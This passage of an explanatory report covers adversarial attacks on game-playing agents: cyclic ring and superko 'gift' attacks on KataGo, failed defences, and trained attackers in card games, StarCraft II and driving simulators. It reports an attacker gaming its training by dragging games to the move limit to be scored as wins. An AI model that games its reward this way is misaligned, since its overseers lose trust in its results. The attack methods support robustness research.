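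That game shows how a person carries out the attack. By move 36, Pelrine had built a small group near the top right for KataGo to surround. By move 95, he had reached a position where KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in its ring around that group, and it did. By move 122, he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that area.

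The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In Pelrine's one loss to JBXKata005 under normal conditions, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. But the attack does not have to be precise. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement still had several holes at move 141, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones, but did neither.

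The earlier pass attack was harder to copy. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, an article about the 2022 version of the research, the novice on the team could not beat KataGo by imitating the attacker. The cyclic attack may be easier to copy because a player can follow it as a general plan and adapt it to the position. But Pelrine was also a far better player than the novice, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* warns that most readers would probably fail if they tried the cyclic attack, because they would understand the plan but lose too many ordinary fights.

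### The novice who beat the attacker

The novice was Tony Wang, one of the lead authors. He beat the cyclic attacker twice and the pass attacker twice, the latter by 253.5 and 314.5 points. These games complete the cycle that the team used to distinguish an exploit from better play.

The comparison is flawed because the attacker's search modeled Wang as if he were KataGo, so it planned for replies that a beginner would often not make. The attacker had the same disadvantage in its month of public games on KGS, so its novice-level rank there may understate its ability.

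FAR AI predicts that the attacker would have lost to Wang even with an accurate model, since it did poorly against some other versions of KataGo. This is plausible, but nobody tested it. The flaw makes it harder to say exactly how bad the attacker is at ordinary Go, but the cycle still holds, because the program that lost to Wang was the same one that beat KataGo.

### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs

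Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker against two programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, which the team estimates is about where KataGo becomes superhuman.

These win rates look like failures next to 97% against KataGo, and a commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* first took them as a sign that the problem was specific to KataGo. Tony Wang replied with a calculation based on Elo ratings. On this scale, a player who wins a share p of games against an opponent should be rated lower by

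D = 400 · log₁₀((1 − p) / p)

A win rate of p = 0.035 corresponds to a rating gap D of about 576 points. The world's top human had a rating of 3,828, so someone who beat him in 3.5% of games would be rated about 3,250, which would put them among the world's best 250 players. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so someone playing ordinary Go would have to be even better to beat it that often, and a player who loses to novices should almost never beat it.

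Five wins give only a rough estimate, but even the bottom of the 95% interval, slightly above 1%, corresponds to a rating of about 3,050, so the attacker's wins must have come from a fault in its opponents. Wang added that the attacker won these games by capturing rings, so this was the same fault. The commenter withdrew the objection.

Two things likely kept the attacker from winning more. First, it had trained only against KataGo, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted its opponents' replies. Second, different programs tend to play different moves, which may make a ring easier or harder to set up. David Wu thought the lack of training against other programs mattered more and expected an attacker trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to win consistently. Pelrine's results fit this view. He beat Leela Zero in six of nine games, probably because he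 could respond to the moves it actually played, though it used fewer visits than it did against the attacker.

Other players confirmed that the attack works against several Go programs. Wang and colleagues list human wins against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program Fine Art. The evidence for Golaxy, another Chinese program, was weaker in early 2023. A video showed it misjudging positions with rings, but this does not prove that anyone could reach such a position in a real game. David Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand and found the same misjudgement.

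The human wins also mean that even programs an attacker can't query are at risk. Players needed neither the network's output nor many practice games against their target. Someone could develop an attack on a public program and then use it against a private one with the same weakness.

### KataGo's estimates during an attack

In games it lost to the attacker, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. This estimate is partly justified while KataGo can still save the ring, so the clearest errors come after that point. In one of Pelrine's games, JBXKata005 could no longer save its ring at move 189, but it played on until move 237, after he had captured the ring.

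Wang and colleagues measured the errors with the cross-entropy loss

L = −ln q

where q is the probability that KataGo gave to the result that actually occurred. An estimate of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 whoever wins. If KataGo estimates its chance at 99% and then loses, q is 0.01 and L is 4.6, so the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. In games the attacker won, KataGo's average loss was high for most of the game. It came close to the level of normal self-play games only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The attacker's own estimates were less confident and changed more gradually.

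### Positions one stone apart

To find out what in the position misled KataGo, the team compared nearly identical boards, one with a complete ring and one without. In one pair, taken from a game between Pelrine and KataGo, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point. The same groups were still alive or dead, and the best moves were the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

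The team then looked for where in the network the difference arose. KataGo's network has about 40 main layers, each transforming the output of the previous one. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every point on the board. The two boards produced fairly similar activations in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board.

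The same channels also differed in a simpler position that the team had constructed by hand, and more faintly when the ring was complete but its stones were safe anyway. They showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken and the team moved an unrelated stone. They also differed between the version of KataGo under attack and a later one trained on ring positions.

These checks make it likely that the channels respond to rings rather than to any small change on the board, but they do not show that the channels cause the bad evaluation. The later version's activations began to diverge from the earlier one's between about layers 16 and 22, so the error may start there and become most visible in layer 26. A more direct test would be to replace the channels' values with those from the board with the broken ring and see whether KataGo's evaluation improves.

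### A counting rule that fails on rings

David Wu proposed the most detailed explanation. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each step updates a point on the board mainly from that point and its immediate neighbours, so information about distant stones has to travel across the board in many small steps. Judging whether a large group is safe requires a rough count of the group's liberties, and Wu suggested that the network adds them up by passing partial counts from stone to stone.

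Suppose a stone receives a count of three liberties from its neighbour to the east and has one liberty of its own to the north. It passes a count of four to the west. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree, because a count that always moves forward never returns to the same stone. In a ring, the count can return to its starting point and continue. If a ring has six liberties and the count goes round twice, the total is 12, and the group looks much safer than it is.

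A correct method would keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Such a method is harder for a network to learn and uses more of its capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they fit within a few steps and occur in nearly every game.

The evidence for this explanation came mainly from edited positions. Wu took various boards that KataGo misjudged and broke the ring, while keeping the inner group surrounded and other important features the same, and the misjudgement consistently disappeared. Whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group made no difference. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that miscounting cannot be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo fails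 specifically when a large ring is present.

The edited positions show that the ring matters, but they don't show that the network is counting liberties. Another method of judging safety that also passes information between neighbours could fail in the same places. Wu was only a little over 70% confident in the general idea, and his figure didn't cover every detail. KataGo also receives some liberty counts as input from a hand-written routine, which is meant to stop it from overlooking captures, but these are evidently not enough to correct its judgement of rings.

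### Convolutional networks or too little practice

Even if Wu is right about how the error arises, it is unclear why training did not remove it. Convolutional networks may be badly suited to recognising large rings, or KataGo's training may have included too few of them.

Every program that Wu tested used a convolutional network and made the same mistake, which supports the first explanation. Go programs had also struggled with ladders, another pattern that stretches across the board. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group, which escapes one step at a time, and the outcome can depend on stones on the far side of the board. KataGo's developers dealt with this by giving the network the results of a separate ladder-reading program. However, the vulnerable programs had also all learned through AlphaZero-style training, so the training could also have caused their shared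 mistake. Wu said in 2023 that he did not know whether a transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly, would do better. Gleave's team later trained one, and an attacker beat it too.

The second explanation is that these positions are rare. Wu estimated that large rings whose stones are not already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years. But KataGo played 56.6 million training games, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about 57,000 games with such a ring. KataGo very likely encountered some, but a simple rule that failed on rings probably lost it so few games that training put little pressure on it to learn a better one.

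KataGo's training provided some direct evidence for this. In December 2022, its developers began using positions with rings to start a tiny fraction of its self-play games. About two months later, Wu reported that the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically and were still improving. A convolutional network can therefore learn to judge at least some rings better with more practice, though KataGo improved more slowly on some types than on others.

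The two explanations can both be true, and Wu's account depends on both, because the network learns the faulty rule first and training then does too little to replace it. A commenter on the same essay described another way they might combine. If the network could not recognise rings in general, extra training might teach it to defend against them in only one corner. The attacker would move to another corner, and by the time KataGo had learned to defend there, it might have forgotten how to defend the first. On that view, extra training would fix individual cases without removing the weakness. KataGo's improvement by early 2023 could not rule this out, since it came from training on positions from attacks the developers already knew about.

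### Whether KataGo is still superhuman

Wang and colleagues call a program superhuman if its estimated rating is higher than the best human's. By that definition, KataGo still qualifies when it searches enough. Losing to Pelrine doesn't change its rating much, because a rating summarises results against many opponents. The first version of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, called KataGo only "near-superhuman" at the search settings tested. The team dropped "near" after beating KataGo at much higher search settings.

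*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses a stricter standard, under which the best programs are not superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat them, whatever the programs' ratings. A commenter thought this was misleading, because people had only carried out a strategy that a computer had found with a lot of computation. Engadget also gave the computer some of the credit in its headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

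One reply compared Pelrine's preparation to that of a chess player who finds a winning line by studying an opponent's games with a computer, a case in which nobody would say the computer had won. "You win games of chess, or go, by knowing things your opponent doesn't," the reply continued. The commenter answered that there must be a limit. If someone could query a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, they might find a way to beat him, but it would be debatable who had really won.

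The comparison with Carlsen supports the stricter standard in one respect, because a weak player would be unlikely to find a simple trick that beat him again and again. A commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* pointed out that human experts remember a trick that beats them, or hear about it from others, so it soon stops working. A program with frozen weights keeps losing to the same trick. KataGo's developers could retrain the program, but copies already in use would remain vulnerable.

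Both sides accepted the results of the games but disagreed about whether "superhuman" should describe a program's usual performance or its worst. FAR AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) had already made this distinction, noting that a program can outplay top professionals in most games and still do worse than an amateur in particular situations. Gleave later adopted the phrase "typically superhuman", according to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, first published in July 2024. David Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

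These qualified phrases are more accurate than either unqualified claim. KataGo's average strength makes it useful for reviewing ordinary games, where large rings are rare. But it will probably lose a match against a strong player who knows the attack, even with 100,000 visits per move.

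## 2022–2026: attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers began to train it against the cyclic attack in December 2022. Over the next year and a half, Gleave's team at FAR AI tested this defence and two of its own: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. The defended programs usually beat the attackers they had trained against, but the team could still train new attackers that beat the programs. Most of these new attackers won by capturing rings of stones.

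### KataGo's own remedy

KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from unusual positions instead of an empty board, so that it practises situations that would otherwise rarely come up. Some of these positions come from the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening that early versions of KataGo misplayed. Training on them eventually corrected the mistake.

The developers tried the same method on rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that at first 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written positions modelled on the attacker's games. Go players online then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. As the developers added positions with these rings, the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo still played both sides of each game, so the developers did not need a trained attacker.

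The original attacker's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but the May 2023 network defended well against it. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this network, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Including its earlier training, the attacker had trained for 3,378 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100), or 13% of what its victim had needed. The remedy had clearly helped, since the original attacker won 97% of games against the 2022 network at the same number of visits. But a superhuman program should hardly ever lose to an opponent that plays like a beginner.

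### Three kinds of robustness

A program's win rate against one attacker shows little about how it would do against others, so Tseng and colleagues defined robustness in three ways.

A program is human-robust if it does not make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. In the definition, a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game can ask a person of ordinary skill, who does not know what will happen later, to choose some of the program's moves. If the person would consistently and intentionally do much better than the program, the program is not human-robust. The improvement must be intentional because beginners often capture stones that are already dead, which usually wastes moves but could ruin a cyclic attack by accident.

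The definition must also specify a set of opponents, because one can invent an opponent against which every program fails. For example, a far stronger player might resign whenever it noticed that a human had taken over.

Training-compute robustness measures how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker. For a program π with a fixed amount of search, it is

R(π, p) = min C(t)

where C(t) is the computation that training method t uses. The minimum covers all methods that produce an attacker which wins at least a share 1 − p of its games against π and uses no more computation per move than π does. Nobody can try every method, so each successful attack only gives an upper limit on R.

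For p = 50%, R is at most the compute used to train the program, because an attacker could repeat that training and get an equally good player, which would win half of the games. An attack therefore reveals a lack of robustness only if it takes much less compute than the victim's training, which is why Tseng and colleagues report the compute used for each attacker as a share of its victim's. With white-box access, R for p = 50% is zero, because an attacker could copy the program.

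Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. For comparison, the program also plays a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the attacker than against the copy, the program is not correcting its mistakes efficiently.

None of the defended programs was human-robust. An amateur could defeat nearly all of the cyclic attacks by capturing the attacker's small group inside the ring before the attacker captured the ring. That group has few liberties, and the attacker has no way to defend it.

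### The gift attack

The team next attacked KataGo's network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. They started one attacker from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings, hoping it would find something new. It won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. The team estimates that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits. Training the attacker took 1,865 GPU-days, 6% of what it took to train the KataGo network.

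The attack relies on superko, a rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly adds a stone to a single stone of its own, and the attacker captures both. Superko forbids KataGo from capturing one stone in return, because that would recreate the position from before it added the stone. The attacker uses the extra turn to complete a second eye for a surrounded group, which makes the group safe.

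*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, shows a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It made its first gift at move 206, which was harmless at the time. By move 263, the attacker had formed one eye in its group at the top of the board, so another gift there would bring the group back to life. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366. The attacker won by 10.5 points.

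KataGo had trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. A KataGo developer who commented on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, found that the network's evaluations of these positions did not change with the superko rule. The developer's best guess was that the network had overgeneralised. Superko almost never affects which move is correct, and the same shape is harmless in many real games because the players reach it by a different order of moves.

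This blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so more search largely fixes it. The attacker's win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine copied the attack against KataGo running without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He suspects the attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search the area thoroughly enough to find the reply. A person would struggle to arrange this balance across the whole board.

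The attacker also learned to exploit its training conditions, as an earlier one had done in Sumo Ants. The training software stopped games after 900 moves and scored them as they stood, so the attacker dragged games out to the limit, which let it "win" from positions it would have lost if play had continued. Once 59% of games were ending this way, the team began counting them as losses, which cut the share to 22%. Penalizing them more heavily than any normal defeat reduced the share to zero.

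### New rings against newer networks

The team also spent several months training the existing cyclic attacker further, regularly replacing its victim with KataGo's latest network. The resulting attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that fewer kinds of ring worked after KataGo's extra training, so the attacker had to specialise.

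In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attacker and the gift attacker to its training. By May 2024, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But the team then trained another attacker that built larger rings and beat the May 2024 network in most games.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's compute as share of victim's | KataGo's visits | Attacker won |
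|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Fixed-shape cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Fixed-shape cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

The compute figures in the table include all the training that an attacker inherited from its predecessors. By the same measure, training the original cyclic attacker took 10% as much compute as training its victim. Wang and colleagues had put it at 14%. The figure is lower here because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.

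The compute needed to update an attacker may matter more in practice. The large-ring attacker began as a copy of the one that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed only 293 more GPU-days of training, about 0.7% of the total used to train its victim. Someone who has a working attack can therefore adapt it to a newer network with very little compute.

Pelrine also copied both of the newer cyclic attacks against the December 2023 network. The fixed-shape attack took him more than 20 attempts, with KataGo using 512 visits. In the game he won, he distracted KataGo with a last threat against the ring that doubled as a valuable capture of some stones attached to it. The large-ring attack was much easier, and he won on his third attempt even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits. A year of training on ring positions had made KataGo harder for a person to beat, but a strong amateur who had studied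 the right games could still win.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could add positions only after somebody had found them. The team's own defence made this systematic by training an attacker and a defender in turn. The defender started as the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, and its first opponent was the original cyclic attacker.

In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and 82% against itself, to stay good at ordinary Go. It trained until its win rate against the attacker levelled off. A new attacker then trained against the frozen defender, usually until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached its compute limit. The team repeated this nine times.

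The defence made the program somewhat weaker. The final defender won 34% of games against the 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, though it was still much stronger than any human.

Each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier attackers, because its training data still included games against them. But the defenders rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the attackers played very poorly.

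The final defender still had serious weaknesses: the ninth attacker won 59% of games against it when it used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. That attacker and all earlier ones together used 26% as much compute as the defender.

If the experiment had stopped earlier, the defence might have seemed to be starting to work, because the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly once their victims used 16 visits or more. But the ninth attacker also beat the defenders from those rounds, even at high visit counts. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on inferior versions of the attack, and two of them had trained only briefly.

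All nine attackers captured rings, but the details varied. In round 2, the group inside the ring was very large. In rounds 7 and 8, it usually contained kos, places where the players can take turns capturing a single stone. In round 9, it was a small diamond. A human who knows how to stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, but the defenders had to learn each variation separately.

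The ninth attacker also beat KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played, in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. It had used about 22% as much compute as that network. KataGo's developers and the team had trained their programs on different examples of the attack, yet both programs had some of the same faults.

### Attackers that had not seen the earlier defenders

The ninth attacker had an advantage because it came from a line of attackers that had practised against every previous defender. Outsiders would normally have access only to the finished program, so the team trained two more attackers against the final defender alone.

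One of these attackers started from the same early version as the gift attacker but ended up capturing rings. It tricks the defender with bamboo joints, a common shape made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. If an opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect the pairs by playing at the other, so they normally can't be separated. The attacker gets the defender to build a ring that includes several of these joints, surrounds the ring, and then threatens to split one joint. The defender connects it, which leaves the whole ring open to capture on the next move. The defender could save the ring by instead capturing one of the many stones the attacker leaves exposed.

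The other attacker started from the finished version of the original cyclic attacker. It passes on its first few turns and later captures a ring of a different shape.

| Attacker | Compute as share of defender's | Won at 512 visits | Won at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo-joint | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| Passing | 9% | 91% | 5% |

Both attackers used 600 visits, slightly more than the defender's 512, but this difference does not explain their success. The bamboo-joint attacker won 13% of games against the 512-visit defender even without searching, and the passing attacker did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

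The sharp drop at 4,096 visits is the best evidence that the defence helped. The original attacker eventually learned to win at high visit counts, but both new attackers stopped improving before they could. By the standard of inference-compute robustness, the final defender did fairly well against the bamboo-joint attacker.

However, the program is still not safe at 4,096 visits, since the ninth attacker won most of its games there. Longer training might also have helped the new attackers. The original attacker had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began to beat KataGo at high visit counts, and Tseng and colleagues found no reliable way to predict such a jump. They considered the amount of compute, the attacker's starting point and the order of its opponents, but none of these fully explained the results.

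The 5% figure for the bamboo-joint attacker's compute is also low partly because the defender's total includes KataGo's original training. Without that, the defence took about 6,600 GPU-days, including the training of the original attacker and the eight later ones that the defender trained against. The bamboo-joint attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, roughly a fifth as much.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

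KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks caused the weakness. To test this, Tseng and colleagues replaced the main part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a type of transformer that divides its input into small squares.

The team trained the transformer from scratch for 563 GPU-days, using only games the program played against itself. The team estimates that the program was just below the level of the highest-rated human in history at 32,768 visits and above it at 65,536. The program won two of three games against professionals and lost the other largely because it misplayed the Flying Dagger. KataGo's developers had used special positions to correct the same weakness. The team did not have those positions, and the transformer seems to have developed the weakness independently.

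The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without extra training. As with its few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, ordinary skill cannot explain this. The team then trained it against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days, after which it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting, and this was the easiest of the attacks he copied in the study.

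The experiment is better evidence about the cause of the weakness than about how much compute is needed to exploit it. In total, the attacker had used 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer, and the extra training alone used 73% as much as training the victim. But the result shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The new attacker also beat a small convolutional program that the team had trained for comparison, so it was not exploiting something peculiar to transformers.

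Making the transformer much deeper seems unlikely to solve the problem on its own, though the team's tests do not rule this out. The transformer in the experiment had 16 layers, perhaps too few to analyse a large ring properly. If that were the cause, it should have coped better on small boards, where rings are shorter, but it was still highly vulnerable on a 13 × 13 board. The team also constructed an 11 × 11 position in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, correctly favouring Black.

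The remaining possible causes of the vulnerability are AlphaZero-style self-play and deep learning more generally. Both the transformer and the small convolutional program became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they got stronger. This began at a lower level of play for the convolutional program, so a transformer may offer slight protection.

Combining convolutional and transformer networks may help more. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates the two types of block and was trained on a million human games. In a test on 24 games that the cyclic attacker had played against KataGo, the probability of a successful attack was 24% for this network and 70% for a purely convolutional one. However, the attacker had never trained against the new network. KataGo's own remedy also looked successful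 until Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker.

### Why known attacks are cheap to stop

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days for the defenders. In round 4, the defender took 8 GPU-days to train and the attacker took 1,195. The overall ratio is only a rough guide, because it includes the ninth attacker, which no defender trained against. Without that attacker, the ratio is about 15 to 1. The team also estimates that an unnecessary stage of the fourth attacker's training took 420 GPU-days.

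Attackers have the advantage even though their training takes much more computation, because this kind of defence requires training both sides. A defender can learn to beat a known attacker quickly, but somebody must first find the attack, which takes most of the computation. The defender must then do the same for every other attack that might work, whereas an opponent needs only one that the defender has missed.

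The number of possible attacks is enormous, even among those that use rings. The developer who commented on *Beyond the Board* listed some of the features that can change how a fight around a ring should go, including the ring's size, whether it has an eye and how large the eye is, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and whether the ring is racing to capture another group before losing its own liberties. Ten features with only two options each would give 1,024 combinations, and many of the real features have more than two options.

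Ordinary capturing races are just as complicated, and even professionals misjudge some of them. But KataGo encounters them constantly in self-play, and what it learns from them does not carry over well enough to the much rarer rings. Each attacker finds one or two of the resulting faults, starts to win, and then has little incentive to look for others. The developer therefore warned against concluding much from the particular kind of ring an attacker uses.

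A person who understands why the group inside a ring must be captured can apply the same reasoning to rings of any size. If a network could generalise like that, a few examples would protect it against most of these attacks, and the effort needed to find each example would matter much less.

### Defences not yet tried on Go

Tseng and colleagues propose training against far more attacks. This would require methods that find attacks with less computation, such as latent adversarial training, which alters the activations inside a network during training to provoke failures. Developers would then not have to train a complete Go-playing attacker for each new example, but they would have to make sure that these artificial failures resemble the ones real moves can cause, which is difficult.

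Another option is to replace plain self-play with training that maintains a population of strategies. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeatedly trains a new policy to beat a mixture of the existing ones, then adds it to the population. AlphaStar's exploiters served a similar purpose. This kind of training might uncover the cyclic attack and produce a policy that counters it, but finding attacks would still take a lot of computation because training each new policy involves a search for weaknesses.

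DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a self-play method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium instead of training a separate attacker for each weakness. Stratego has a far larger game tree than Go, so size alone does not rule out using the method for Go. But an approximate equilibrium can still contain serious errors in rare positions, and only a new attacker could show whether positions with rings were among them.

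A victim could also keep learning while it is in use. The attacker would then no longer face a fixed opponent, and the same trick might not work for long. This would be less effective against someone who had prepared on a private copy, since one unexpected win may be all they need. The program would also have to avoid learning bad habits from opponents trying to mislead it.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

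The May 2024 network is no longer KataGo's strongest. When Tseng and colleagues tested it, KataGo's developers had already begun to release larger, stronger networks, which the team left out because its attack software did not support them. Volunteers were still contributing to KataGo's training in May and June 2025, according to the project's news posts.

In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator said that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, and he credited examples that the developers had added by hand. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because some combination of a large enough ring and unusual surroundings will still mislead the network. This fits the results up to May 2024, in which KataGo did well against attacks it had seen but badly against new ones.

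By August 2026, the KataGo project had also released a transformer-based network. *Transformers are here*, a note from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the network is significantly stronger than its predecessors at about the same speed and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The note does not mention rings, and greater strength did not protect earlier versions.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained attacker against any KataGo network from after May 2024. The large-ring attacker's 56% win rate at 65,536 visits therefore cannot be used to estimate how vulnerable the program is today. The current transformer may well be harder to beat than the one Gleave's team built, which had much less training and was not trained on special ring positions.

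## 2021–2026: trained attackers outside robot contests and Go

Unlike a Go player, who sees the whole board and faces one opponent, a car or drone sees only part of its surroundings and shares them with teammates, strangers and perhaps enemies. Researchers have trained attackers in simulations with each of these features, and many victims did far worse than usual. It is often harder than in Go to tell whether a victim made a mistake or met an obstacle that would have stopped any agent. Nearly all the results come from simulation, but one team reports a successful attack on real robots.

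### Hidden cards

Legends of Code and Magic is a card game designed for AI competitions. Players build 30-card decks and battle without seeing each other's hands or the order of the cards still to come. At the start of a battle, there are about 2¹⁰¹ possible arrangements of the hidden cards. ByteRL, which won the 2022 competition, chooses its moves with a neural network and does no search. Haluška and Schmid later trained an opponent that beat ByteRL in about 90% of games.

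Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, built a search agent using a network trained to imitate the competition's runner-up. On each turn, the agent lists promising plans, deals out the hidden cards at random many times, and estimates how each plan would turn out in each deal. It then picks the plan with the best average result. The method is unsound in theory because it evaluates every deal as if the cards were face up, although real players can't see the hidden cards. An agent like this could play well and still be easy to exploit.

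The two agents were almost equally strong. Under the competition's time limit, the search agent won 51.35% (95% interval 50.4% to 52.3%) of 10,000 games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained attackers against frozen copies of ByteRL and of the search agent at two settings. The table gives each attacker's average win rate over the last five evaluations, and its best.

| Victim | Attacker won, end of training | Attacker won, best evaluation |
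|---|---|---|
| ByteRL (no search) | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search agent, 16 deals | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search agent, 64 deals | 69.3% | 74.5% |

With 16 deals, the attackers won 90% of games against ByteRL and 62% against the search agent, although the two agents were nearly even when they played each other. Both sides had the same decks, so no opponent would average more than 50% against an agent without weaknesses.

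Some of the 28 points may come from the setup. In the attack tests, the search agent knew which cards were in its opponent's deck, while in the 10,000 games it had to guess. In other tests, the agent won 59.6% of games against ByteRL when it knew the deck and 50.5% when it assumed that every available card was equally likely. It also used far fewer deals in the attack tests than the 384 it could use in competition, so the tests don't show how exploitable the competition version is. Oddly, the agent was easier to exploit with 64 deals than with 16. Still, as in Go, search made attacks less effective without stopping them.

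### Bystanders as attackers

An adversarial policy can control a neutral agent instead of the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained attackers that took no side in the victims' task. In small StarCraft II battles, the victims controlled one army and the game's built-in program usually controlled the other. The attackers controlled neutral units that could not directly harm the victims' army. In Highway-env, a simple driving simulator, the attackers were other cars on the road.

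The attackers had no access to the victims' networks or rewards, and they saw only their own part of the scene. At the end of each episode, they learned whether the victims had failed and what state they were in. A single signal at the end says little about which moves mattered, so the team trained a second network to divide it among the steps. That network minimised

L = (R − Σ r̂ₜ)²

where R is the reward for the episode's outcome and r̂ₜ is the network's estimate of the reward at step t, based on what the attackers had seen. The estimates therefore had to add up to the true result. In one battle, attackers trained this way settled on a strategy after 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million for an older reward design.

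The table shows how often the victims succeeded.

| Task | Without the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed squads of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway: three victim cars, three attackers | 100% | 12% |
| Junction: one victim car, three attackers | 72% | 28% |

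The cause of these large drops is unclear because, unlike Gleave and colleagues, Peng and colleagues did not test blinded victims. Neutral soldiers can block a path even if they never shoot, and three hostile cars could probably box in or hit a careful human driver too. Testing a competent driver in the same traffic would help show how much of the damage came from the victims' own mistakes. The car at the junction drove poorly even without an attack, failing 28% of the time.

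The team tried several defences. In one StarCraft II battle, retraining the victims against fixed attackers raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80%. But their success rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%, so they had largely forgotten the original task. PATROL, the 2023 defence with a mathematical guarantee, did better in the one-against-one battle, where the victim won 82% of the time under attack and 98% without one. But after the team changed the number of attackers and retrained the attackers, the victim won only 38% of the time. PATROL's guarantee assumes a two-player zero-sum game, so it does not cover bystanders.

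Other researchers have trained attackers for driving. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) took a driving agent that had learned among rule-based cars and trained the surrounding cars to make it fail, which lowered its reward. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) argues that an attacker can cause a crash at only a few moments. It reports that an attacker trained with this in mind caused more collisions than earlier methods did.

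A defence against one kind of attack may not help with another. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a driving agent trains alongside an adversary that distorts its observations, and a constraint keeps the agent's actions similar with and without the distortion. This makes sense when only the observations change, but a hostile car changes the actual traffic, and the agent should react to it.

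### A teammate as attacker

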